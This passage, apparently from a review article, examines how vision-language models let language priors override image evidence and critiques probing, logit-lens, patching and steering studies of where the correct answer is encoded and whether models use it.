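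Chenhao Zhang also found cases that come closer to a model failing to use visual information it has. When models reasoned in writing, they sometimes stated the wrong depth order after getting it right in a direct answer. A probe on a middle layer could still decode the true order at the word where the model stated the wrong one.

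## When expectations from language override the image

When a question has a usual answer, a model can often get it right without using the image, as with the questions about above and below. Conflict tests remove this advantage by showing something that contradicts what the model has learned to expect, such as a blue banana or a dog with five legs. The expected answer is then always wrong. The type of error is also informative, because "yellow" for the blue banana matches the expectation and "green" does not.

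### Recoloured objects

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built the Visual-Counterfact dataset to test VLMs on objects with unusual colours and sizes. They collected photographs of objects with a typical colour, such as strawberries, and changed the hue while keeping the texture and shading. They chose each new colour from the common colours that a VLM ranked as least likely for the object. This gave 575 pairs of ordinary and recoloured images. Another 877 pairs reverse the usual sizes of two objects, for example by making a fly larger than a strawberry.

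Three models answered questions about either the object shown ("What color is this strawberry?") or most objects of its kind ("What color are most strawberries?"). The table gives the percentage of colour questions answered correctly.

| Model | "This", ordinary image | "This", recoloured | "Most", ordinary image | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next 7B | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
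| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

Recolouring lowered accuracy on the "this" questions by at most 4.2 points. The errors were mostly disagreements about hue, such as gold versus orange. The models did much worse on the "most" questions, where they often reported the colour in the picture when asked for general knowledge. On this dataset, the image overrode the expectation far more often than the reverse.

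Golovanevsky and colleagues also steered the answers. They took the average difference between the two questions' hidden states at the answer position and added it to runs that had produced the usual colour. This changed 90% to 94% of the answers to the colour in the image. Steering in the opposite direction worked in 46% to 57% of cases. Both questions came with the same recoloured image, so the difference mainly encodes which question to answer and adds no information about the strawberry.

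### Familiar objects with an extra part

Counting tests produce many more errors that match the expected answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used images in which birds and mammals had an extra leg, the Adidas logo had an extra stripe, flags had the wrong number of stars or stripes, and chessboards had missing or replaced pieces. Five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of all their answers were the ones that would have been right for the unaltered versions.

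Accuracy was 2.1% for animal legs, 2.3% for the rows and columns of game boards, 6.1% for logos, 9.3% for flags and 26.3% for chess pieces. The average would be 11.4% without the optical illusions, which are yes/no questions that the models answered at chance level (50.9%). Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which reached 30.7%, mostly because it counted chess pieces well (84.7%). It still got only 4.8% of the leg counts right.

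Moondream, a 2-billion-parameter model that counts by marking the position of each item, got 74.4% of the leg counts right, so the images are not too hard for VLMs in general. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, or changed it so that the subject looked less familiar, the five models' average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. Telling the models to rely only on what is visible added just 1.9 points.

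A model can also give the expected answer by miscounting. If it overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog, it will answer "four" with or without an expectation about dogs. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because its 554 image pairs include missing as well as added parts. The 16 models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, while people got 97.5% of the altered ones right. The usual number accounted for 77% of the models' errors. Models gave it most often when a part was missing, in 64% to 67% of answers, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added. Expectation explains the errors on missing parts better than oversight does, because a model that overlooks parts would count too few, rather than report four legs on a three-legged animal.

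Recognising an object in the picture can be enough to trigger the usual count, even when the question doesn't name the object. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy hardly changed. They infer that the knowledge originates on the vision side, but a model could recognise the bird visually and then recall a fact it learned from text.

Several interventions helped a little. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images had been altered. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that models attended more to the counted parts when they answered correctly, by 35% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% in Gemma-3-4B. But increasing this attention recovered an average of only 3.3 points of the 42-point drop, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little attention to the counted parts, at least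 of the kind the researchers could correct, therefore explains few of the errors.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models enlarged views of the altered part. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it made little difference to several open models or even hurt their performance. The prompts mention the usual answer before asking the question, so their wording may partly explain GPT-5's reported drop from 78.3% to 46.7%.

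### A probe for the fifth leg

Vo and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the encoder registers the extra leg. They chose LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, one of the models that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had probed with drawings of lines and circles. The probes had to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the average of the vectors at each stage. Vo and colleagues trained them on 5,598 images and tested them on 696. As a control, they repeated the test with drawings of four or five rectangles, for which there is no usual number.

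| Accuracy (guessing: 50%) | Mammals | Mammals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe before the projector | 95.3% | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.2% | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| Probe at the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Model's answers | 49.7% | 42.0% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the change and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. Such overriding may explain only part of the readout gap, which is 46 points for the mammals but still 34 points for the rectangles. This small model evidently has trouble telling four from five even when no memorised knowledge contradicts the image.

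The probe may also have had an easier task with the mammals. Vo and colleagues made the five-legged animals by having an image generator edit pictures of ordinary ones. If the four-legged pictures did not go through the same editing, the probe could have learned to detect traces of it. Editing the ordinary pictures too, without changing the number of legs, would rule this out.

### A contest between two answers

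Nooralahzadeh and colleagues traced the conflict through the layers of ten models, using 493 recoloured objects and 727 altered size comparisons from Visual-Counterfact. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the answer position and compared the image's answer ("blue") with the expected one ("yellow"), scoring each by the highest logit among its six written forms. The crossover layer is the first layer where the image's answer scores higher and still leads in the next layer. For example, if "yellow" leads 6 to 4 at layer 12, and "blue" leads 7 to 6 at layer 13 and 9 to 6 at layer 14, the crossover layer is 13.

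The table gives the results for colour. The encoding ratio and the patching column are explained below.

| Model | Crossover, share of depth | Image's answer ahead at the end | Encoding ratio, successes to failures | Answers flipped by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 7B | 36% | 91% | 1.01 | 82% |
| LLaVA-Next 7B | 40% | 82% | 1.02 | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42% | 91% | 1.20 | 78% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 60% | 96% | 1.00 | 68% |
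| BLIP-2 | 62% | 92% | 1.09 | not tested |
| InternVL2 8B | 66% | 58% | 0.96 | 63% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71% | 75% | 1.02 | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 52% | 91% | 0.81 | 73% |
| InternVL2 26B | 37% | 87% | 0.99 | 72% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 57% | 96% | 0.96 | 84% |

An early crossover does not guarantee that a model will settle on the image's answer. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2 8B cross over at similar depths, but LLaVA-OneVision settles on the image's answer in 96% of cases and InternVL2 8B in only 58%. Larger versions do better in two families, rising from 58% to 87% in InternVL2 and from 75% to 96% in Qwen2-VL, while LLaVA-1.5 stays at 91%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write that the crossover comes earlier in larger models, but in LLaVA-1.5 it comes later.

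The size comparisons are less reliable. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger, the results agreed with the original ones only 48% to 54% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models react to keywords in these questions.

### Whether failures encode the colour less well

If the models failed because they had not registered the colour, their internal states should contain less evidence of it in failures than in successes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between the hidden states for the recoloured and the ordinary image, three quarters of the way to the crossover layer. The encoding ratio in the table is the average distance in successes divided by the average in failures, and it is close to 1 in most models. Distances are significantly larger in successes for LLaVA-1.5 7B, but significantly larger in failures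 for three other models.

They also trained linear probes, which reached an AUC above 0.86 in every model only a tenth of the way through the layers. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between the models' successes and failures. This is the most direct evidence that the colour remains readable when a model gives the expected answer instead.

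It is less certain exactly what the probes detect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe them as classifying the visual attribute, but in their limitations they suggest that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. The existing probes may therefore have learned a coarser distinction, such as whether a banana has been recoloured, without identifying its new colour as blue.

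The comparison of final scores may also count some correct answers as failures. By that comparison, InternVL2 8B follows the image in 58% of cases, but its accuracy before steering in the steering experiment is 83.6%, on 293 images from the same set, so the two measures must differ. One possible reason is that the model sometimes begins its reply with a word like "The", in which case the scores of "blue" and "yellow" at that position don't determine the answer. The results for InternVL2 26B fit this explanation. For two of eight phrasings, including "Can you tell me the color of the banana?", the image's answer led in only 55% to 57% of cases, while it stayed above 76% for the others. If many of the 8B model's supposed failures are correct answers in full sentences, we would expect them to encode the colour as well as the successes do.

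Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then asked what predicts a model's success rate. Across the seven smaller models, success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the final gap between the two scores and 0.198 with encoding strength. The first correlation does not identify a cause, because it is nearly true by definition. A model succeeds on an item when the gap is positive, so models with a larger average gap will usually succeed more often.

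The second figure is based on seven models whose distances are on very different scales. The average distance is 179 in Janus-Pro and under 4 in LLaVA-Next, but this difference is weak evidence of which model encodes colour better. The same problem affects an analysis of 3,451 model-image pairs, in which encoding strength predicted success with an AUC of only 0.528. When the models are pooled, the differences in scale can hide any relation between encoding strength and success within a single model. The comparison of successes and failures within each model avoids this problem and is more convincing.

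### What replacing the states shows

To establish causation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched the model's states for the ordinary image into its run on the recoloured image, at every position of a layer near the crossover. The answer changed from the recoloured image's colour to the expected colour in 60% to 84% of cases. The rate was 79% to 94% among cases where the model had answered with the image's colour before the patching.

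Patching every position forces the model to output the donor's first word, so the flip rate mostly measures how often the model gives the usual colour for an ordinary object. In Golovanevsky and colleagues' test of three models, that rate was 82% to 87%. None of the 900 patched runs changed in the opposite direction, which is unsurprising because every donor image shows the usual colour.

Replacing only the image tokens produced nearly the full effect in most models, though only 70% of it in Qwen2-VL 7B and 81% in InternVL2 8B. Replacing only the text tokens flipped at most 2% of answers. At this depth, the colour information that determines the answer is therefore still mainly in the image tokens. But replacing those tokens is much like replacing the banana in the image. It confirms that the model uses colour information when it answers "blue", but doesn't explain why it sometimes answers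 "yellow".

Explaining the failures would require an intervention that changes a wrong "yellow" to "blue" without adding evidence from another image. The steering experiment by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues comes closer. They either added their steering direction for altered images or adjusted selected features that a separate network had extracted from the hidden states. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. In InternVL2 8B, which gained the most, the intervention corrected 14 of about 48 errors and introduced 3 new ones.

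These results are for the best of five layers, and the paper gives no comparison with random directions. It also reports accuracy only for recoloured images. Pushing the model towards "this object has an unusual colour" could improve accuracy on those images while making it misreport the colour of ordinary bananas. Even if the gain is real, it leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

### Attention heads that bring in the usual colour

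Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied the opposite failure, in which a model reports the colour in the image when the question asks for the object's usual colour. They showed five models 467 recoloured objects from Visual-Counterfact and asked what colour each object is "here" or "usually". Accuracy was at least 86% on "here" questions but between 17.7% and 55.7% on "usually" questions. When the objects had their ordinary colours, accuracy on "usually" questions was above 91%.

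To find the components that decide between the two answers, they kept the image fixed and exchanged states between the two questions at the answer position. They did this for whole layers, for single attention heads and for MLPs, the sublayers that process each position separately after attention. With Δ as the usual colour's logit minus the image colour's logit, the effect of a patch is

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_receiver) / (Δ_donor − Δ_receiver)

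R is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it reproduces the donor's preference. For example, if Δ is −2 in the receiver, 4 in the donor and 1 after patching, R is 0.5. Most heads scored close to 0 in both directions. Between 2.5% and 4.8% scored noticeably further from 0, mostly in the second half of the network. These were either "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards the donor's, or "suppressing" heads, which moved it away.

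Lietzow and colleagues then set the output of all promoting heads to zero at the answer position. The table shows how often this changed the answers. For the last column, they instead selected the heads by keeping the question fixed and exchanging states between the ordinary and the recoloured image.

| Model | Promoting heads | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed | Heads selected by changing the image: "usually" / "here" |
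|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

Without these heads, the models mostly answered "usually" questions with the colour in the image, while their answers to "here" questions hardly changed. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models follow the image by default and that a small set of heads has to actively bring in stored knowledge. Removing MLPs had a similar but weaker effect, which they interpret as evidence that MLPs amplify that knowledge.

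The promoting heads appear to have two roles. "Writing" heads in late layers put the answer directly into the hidden state. The researchers took the difference between such a head's outputs for the two questions and applied the output step to it. The image's colour was among the 20 highest-ranked words in over 80% of cases. The same test doesn't reveal the colour in earlier "routing" heads, but they still affect the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads attend more to the image for "here" questions, by 19 to 24 percentage points on average. In PaliGemma, their attention hardly changes, so they must pass on different information from the same places.

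A simpler explanation is that some of these heads respond to the word "usually". A model that fails to process that word will answer about the picture instead, so its "usually" answers will change while its "here" answers stay the same. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry may partly reflect how the model processes the two prompts. As a check, they cite the heads selected by changing the image, whose removal changes at most 40.6% of "here" answers. But in the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, removing those heads affects "here" answers much more than "usually" answers. So in at least some models, answers based on the image also depend on particular heads, and the strong asymmetry holds only for heads selected by changing the question.

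The promoting heads are not specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on images from WHOOPS!, a collection of scenes that defy common sense, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and found most of the same heads. Removing the promoting heads changed 38% to 59% of the "usually" answers but only 4% to 14% of the "here" answers. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 17 to 33 images per model. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports a related test on two models, in which suppressing attention to the image in the heads that favour the image's answer in a conflict did not lower accuracy on POPE, the test for reporting absent objects. Those heads are apparently not needed for ordinary recognition.

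### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute errors to the expected answer overriding the image, while Lietzow and colleagues find that the image is hard to override. Both claims can be true because the studies ask different questions and examine different errors. The two groups agree that models usually report the recoloured object correctly when asked about it, and that the colour reaches the language model.

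The two studies seem to disagree about which answer appears first. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' analysis, the expected answer leads in early layers and the image's answer later overtakes it. Lietzow and colleagues write that visual information appears first and prior knowledge later. They found that inserting the state from a "here" question into a "usually" question changes half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than the reverse does. This test measures when a state can redirect the answer, whereas the logit lens shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. An early lead for "yellow" on the lens may reflect only that the question contains the word "banana".

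The patching results also seem to conflict, probably because the two studies patched different layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that replacing the answer position's state flips at most 1% of answers, and conclude that this standard method fails in VLMs. Lietzow and colleagues find that it works, even when the two runs differ only in the image. When the state is replaced near the crossover, later layers can still copy the original colour from the visual tokens and undo the replacement. When it is replaced at a later layer, the answer position has already received most of the information used to produce the answer.

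Neither study shows why a model answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana in an image. Lietzow and colleagues excluded such errors because they analysed only the images for which a model had answered both questions correctly (between 73 and 212 of the 467). Removing their promoting heads in the excluded cases would directly test whether those heads cause the errors. If the answers changed to "blue", the heads that supply the usual colour when a model is asked for it would also be causing these mistakes.

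## Whether the readable answer influences the model's output

A probe can still read a blue banana's colour when a model answers "yellow", but the model's later layers may never use the signal that the probe reads. If so, strengthening that signal would not correct the answer. In *Encoded but Disconnected* (October 2026), Genpei Zhang looked for such unused signals in questions about whether an object is in the picture. He concluded that they are common and have almost no effect on the output, but both findings are weaker than they appear.

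### The right answer in the middle layers

Genpei Zhang collected 200 wrong answers from each of three models on the adversarial version of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. He applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and counted an error as a hit if the lens ranked the right answer first in at least one middle layer. The hit rate was 74.5% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% for InternVL3-8B.

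With two possible answers and many layers to search, chance alone can easily produce a hit, meaning at least one layer that ranks the right answer first. The search covered 13 layers in LLaVA, 12 in Qwen and 21 in InternVL3. If each of 12 layers independently had a 20% chance of ranking the right answer first, at least one would do so in 93% of cases. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 20%. On the MMVP benchmark, where the answers were option letters, LLaVA's hit rate was only 29.5%.

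Genpei Zhang reports that the middle layers favour "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases where the model wrongly answers "no", but favour "no" in under 5% of cases where it wrongly answers "yes". This suggests that the middle layers may lean towards "yes" whatever the image shows. If so, they would favour the correct answer for every wrong "no" and for no wrong "yes", and the share of errors in which they favour the correct answer would simply equal the share that are wrong "no" answers.

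| Model | Wrong "no" | Wrong "yes" | Hit rate expected from a constant "yes" | Reported hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 148 | 52 | 74% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 158 | 42 | 79% | 91.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 84 | 116 | 42% | 68.5% |

In LLaVA, a constant "yes" would account for 148 of the 149 hits, so the lens gives no evidence that this model's middle layers have detected the object.

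The figures for the other two models are inconsistent. Even if every wrong "no" from Qwen was a hit, an overall rate of 91.0% requires hits on at least 24 of its 42 wrong "yes" answers, or 57%. For InternVL3 the minimum is 53 of 116, or 46%. Both contradict the reported "under 5%". If the overall rates are correct, a constant "yes" can't explain all the hits in these models, but layers that switch between the two answers could. Ruling this out requires knowing how often a middle layer favours the *wrong* answer when the model's final answer is right, which the paper doesn't report.

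The paper reports that when LLaVA answers correctly, the right answer is among its five highest-ranked words 57.7% of the time at layer 18 and 98.5% at layer 19. This rise may only mean that the model has recognised a yes/no question, because "yes" and "no" can both be among the top five.

### Three kinds of error and two corrections

Genpei Zhang sorts the errors into three categories, based on each model's supposed default answer: "yes" for LLaVA and "no" for the other two. A wrong answer that matches the default is a "prior override". Any other error is "encoded but disconnected" if the lens finds the right answer in the middle layers, and a "perception failure" if it doesn't.

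On yes/no questions, the first category depends only on which word the model said. When the middle layers favour "yes" and the model wrongly answers "no", the error counts as encoded but disconnected in LLaVA and as a prior override in Qwen. The models' assumed default answers also fit their errors poorly. Wrong "no" answers make up 74% of LLaVA's errors, even though it supposedly says "yes" too readily. A classifier trained to predict the category from the lens scores was right for 68.0% of Qwen's errors, fewer than the 79% it would have got right by always naming the largest category.

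Different corrections worked for different categories of error, which Genpei Zhang takes as evidence that the categories reflect real mechanisms. For LLaVA, adding the lens scores from layer 12 to the model's final scores corrected 122 of 142 encoded-but-disconnected errors (85.9%) and none of 51 prior overrides. But it also corrected 6 of the 7 wrong "no" answers for which no middle layer had ranked "yes" first. If layer 12's scores favour "yes" on every question, adding them would turn both wrong and correct "no" answers into "yes" and leave wrong "yes" answers unchanged.

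For Qwen and InternVL3, the correction was an instruction to say "yes" when in doubt. It corrected 31 of Qwen's 158 wrong "no" answers and 19 of InternVL3's 89, but only 2 of the two models' combined 153 wrong "yes" answers. The instruction would produce this pattern whatever caused the errors. Genpei Zhang does not present either correction as a usable method, and notes that applying a single correction to the whole benchmark does not raise accuracy.

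### A patching test that could hardly succeed

Genpei Zhang used activation patching to test whether the middle layers' answer affects the output. Each patch copied the state at one position in one layer from a question the model had answered correctly (the donor) to one it had answered wrongly (the receiver). The position was the first token, the last visual token or the last text token. The patch succeeded if the receiver's answer became correct.

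At the best combination of layer and position, this happened in 0 of 50 pairs for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen and 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Genpei Zhang concludes that the answer in the middle layers does not drive the output.

The choice of donors undermines this conclusion. Genpei Zhang used only pairs with different correct answers. When there are only two possible answers, the donor's answer is therefore the same as the receiver's wrong answer. Suppose a model wrongly answers "no" when asked whether there is a chair in the picture. The donor must then be a question that the model correctly answered "no". The donor's states support "no", but the patch counts as a success only if the answer changes to "yes", so even a layer that fully determined the answer would score 0%.

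A more informative test would start with cases the model answers correctly and count how often the output changes to the donor's opposite answer. That would show whether the replaced state can control the output, but not whether the "yes" that the lens detects when the model wrongly answers "no" affects the output. Testing that would require strengthening or weakening the receiver's own signal, with random changes of equal size as a control.

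The null result has other limits. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 7.1%, and for InternVL3, which had one success in 50, the upper limit is 10.6%. Replacing one of several hundred visual tokens leaves most of the image in place. Replacing the whole state of the last text token changes more than the "yes" or "no" that the lens reads, because it also replaces what the model has gathered about the question with information about a different question.

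Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested the same type of question with a patch that can succeed, and their five models included InternVL3-8B. They added enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored the original output of one attention layer or MLP and measured how far the correct answer recovered. On average, restoring a group of components together had an effect only 32% as large as the sum of their separate effects. Many components apparently carry the same information, so changing one may have little effect even if the model uses that information.

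Scaling down the components that were more active when models reported absent objects cut such errors by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Scaling down random components brought no systematic reduction. But if wrong "yes" answers become rarer and accuracy doesn't rise, wrong "no" answers must have become more common, so part of the effect may be a general shift towards "no".

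### One attention head in InternVL3

Genpei Zhang also replaced the outputs of single attention heads. In LLaVA, the highest rate for any head was 1 success in 32. For Qwen, the paper reports no successes in 12,600 attempts, but the numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs it lists multiply to 100,800, so it is unclear how much of the model the search covered.

One head in layer 20 of InternVL3 was different. Replacing its output at the last text position corrected 13 of 50 errors. Genpei Zhang repeated the test on 50 other pairs, with four controls:

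| Change in InternVL3 | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 2: donor's output | 16 of 50 |
| Same head: random vector of the same length | 7 of 50 |
| Same head: zeros | 5 of 50 |
| Another head in layer 20: donor's output | 0 of 50 |
| A head in layer 19: donor's output | 3 of 50 |

The repetition makes a chance finding unlikely. But the donors' answers matched the receivers' mistakes, so they can't have supplied the right answer. The corrections more likely came from removing something that supported the wrong answer, which would explain why zeros and random vectors also corrected some errors.

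The head also doesn't seem to retrieve the answer from the image. It directs 96.0% of its attention to its own position and 0.3% to the visual tokens, and "yes" and "no" are never among the five words its output promotes most. The change was tested only on examples the model had answered wrongly, so it remains open whether it would also turn correct answers into wrong ones.

### Why other interventions do change answers

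Other researchers have changed VLMs' answers by intervening on the models' internal states, in some studies for most of the cases tested. The table compares where they intervened and whether they needed to know the correct answer to choose the intervention.

| Study | Change | Right answer needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Hid the tokens of some black stones on boards the model counts correctly | No, only the stones' locations | Count almost always fell by the number hidden, for up to three stones |
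| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Replaced all image tokens in one layer with those of the ordinary-coloured object | No | 51% to 84% of answers changed to the usual colour |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Replaced the answer position's state with the one from a different question about the same image | No | At least half of the answers changed in later layers |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | Pushed the answer position from the stated count towards the true count | Yes | Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one dataset |
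| Zhaoning Zhang | Removed or amplified the probe's directions at the answer position | No | Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points |
| Genpei Zhang | Replaced one position's state in the middle layers | Yes, to choose the donor | At most 1 in 50 errors corrected |

Some of these disagreements arise because the researchers intervened at different places in the model. *Counting Circuits* reports that patching all image tokens in early and middle layers, up to about layer 15, changes the stated count. After that, the information moves to the positions that trigger the answer. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) reports a similar shift from the changed part of the input to the final token in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, based on 15 to 25 examples per model.

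In the five models Lietzow and colleagues studied, most of the effect of replacing the answer position's state builds up over 7 to 16 layers, starting between 52% and 76% of the way through the network. Genpei Zhang's searches started earlier, at about 38% of the depth in LLaVA and 36% in Qwen. Many of the patches in those searches may therefore have come too early to affect the answer.

Patching results also depend on which visual tokens are swapped. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on the left-right order of two coloured squares. Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably reverse the model's answer, but swapping them together with the tokens for the surrounding strips of background did. A researcher who patches only the object's tokens could therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not use the spatial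 information.

Other disagreements arise because some studies use the right answer to choose the intervention. El-Shangiti and colleagues' steering supplies the true count, so it could raise accuracy even if the model never had that count. Zhaoning Zhang removes or amplifies the signal already present along the probe's directions, without adding the right answer. If the output depended on that signal, amplifying it should correct some errors and removing it should cause some, but neither happened.

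At least one disagreement remains. Zhaoning Zhang also pushed states along the probe's directions towards an answer that the probe had not predicted, much as El-Shangiti and colleagues do with counts. This changed at most 1.6% of answers, no more than random directions did. Pushing the same layer along the direction that the model's output step uses for a letter changed 9.6% to 18.6% of answers on photographs of the same scene, while random pushes changed at most 1.8%. The probe had evidently found a direction that separates the answers but has little influence on which one the model gives.

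In El-Shangiti and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changes along the probe's directions did alter the model's answers. Their model had 1 billion parameters, while Zhaoning Zhang's had about 8 billion, and the changes they made were very large. Nobody has tried both tasks in one model with changes of the same relative size, so the reason for the different results is unknown.

The large effects obtained without the right answer also come mainly from questions the model had answered correctly. They don't show that the model would correct its wrong answers if it relied more on the information a probe can read.

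### Near-perfect probes and few corrected errors

Work on text-only models suggests that a highly accurate probe may be of little help in correcting errors. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 short patient cases and messages, 144 of which described a hazard that required action. A linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written replies identified only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). The abstract also reports that one intervention corrected 20% of missed hazards, but this was in a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of named medical concepts that researchers can adjust.

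| Model and intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hazard features adjusted | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, steering at layer 22 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

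In Steerling-8B, random changes corrected more errors than targeted changes did. The targeted changes also suppressed the hazard concepts, so general disruption explains their 17 corrections better than improved use of medical knowledge does.

The results for Qwen are the relevant ones because the probe was trained on Qwen's states. Both steering methods added the difference between the average state for detected hazards and the average state for missed ones. They did this at neighbouring layers, each at the highest strength tested. Basu and colleagues computed this difference from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. At layer 23, they did not test a random direction at the strength that worked best. At half that strength, steering produced a net gain of 10 correct detections, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6. This is evidence of a real but limited effect. Their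 comparison leaves out false alarms on the 256 harmless cases, and steering the model towards reporting hazards could easily increase those false alarms.

The gap between the probe and the replies is also smaller than the 53 points the paper reports. Basu and colleagues calculated that figure by subtracting the share of hazards detected from the probe's AUC, which is a different measure. They scored the replies by searching for keywords, and a better search raised the share of hazards detected from 45.1% to 72.9%.

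The probe may have succeeded partly because the hazardous and harmless cases came mostly from different sources. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that distinguished only the two sources would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe also used an average over all positions in the text, whereas the steering changed only the last position, so some of the information the probe used may have been at positions the steering did not change.

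*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports a similar limit for arithmetic problems in text. Steering corrected some wrong answers but made some correct ones wrong, with no consistent gain. Steering at several points mainly increased the number of correct answers that became wrong.

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags likely errors for human review. Such a monitor doesn't require the model's later layers to use what the probe reads. El-Shangiti and colleagues' error probe works the same way, except that it sends the question back to the model instead of to a person.

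## What share of errors leaves the evidence unused

Veikherman and colleagues estimated the share of wrong answers for which the model had usable evidence, using questions about an object's colour, material or shape and allowing for mistakes by their own probe. Most of the studies so far do not show this share, because they compare a readout with the model's answers on one task. Veikherman and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 images from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a collection of photographs with over 17 objects each on average. Annotators marked where the objects are and which attributes they have or lack.

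### A probe built on word ranks

Each question named an object and listed the possible answers, which were 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong. Veikherman and colleagues want to measure μ, the share of these errors in which the visual tokens contain enough evidence for the right answer. Nobody can observe this share directly, so they approximate it with a probe that has to find evidence of both the object and its attribute.

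To check for an attribute, the method applies the logit lens to every visual token inside the object's marked region. For a red traffic light, a token's score is the share of word forms for the other ten colours that rank below the best-ranked form of "red". Averaging the scores over the region gives one number per layer. Each attribute value has a small classifier, trained on attributes that annotators marked as present or absent, which turns these numbers into a yes or no. A classifier shared by all the values in a category also worked on values it had not seen in training, so the ranks carry information about attributes.

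The best probe for the object measured how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the marked region. Combining the two parts gave an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

### From detections to bounds

The simplest estimate of μ is the share of errors in which the probe detects the evidence. This was 84.4% for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. But the probe can miss evidence that is there and report evidence that is not. To limit the effect of these mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues ran the probe on two edited versions of each image. One degrades the object by adding noise at 30% strength, and the other emphasises it by blurring everything else. With M = 1 for a detection and M = 0 for none, and all probabilities calculated among the original errors, the bounds are

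1 − P(M = 0) / P(M = 0 after degrading) ≤ μ ≤ P(M = 1) / P(M = 1 after emphasising)

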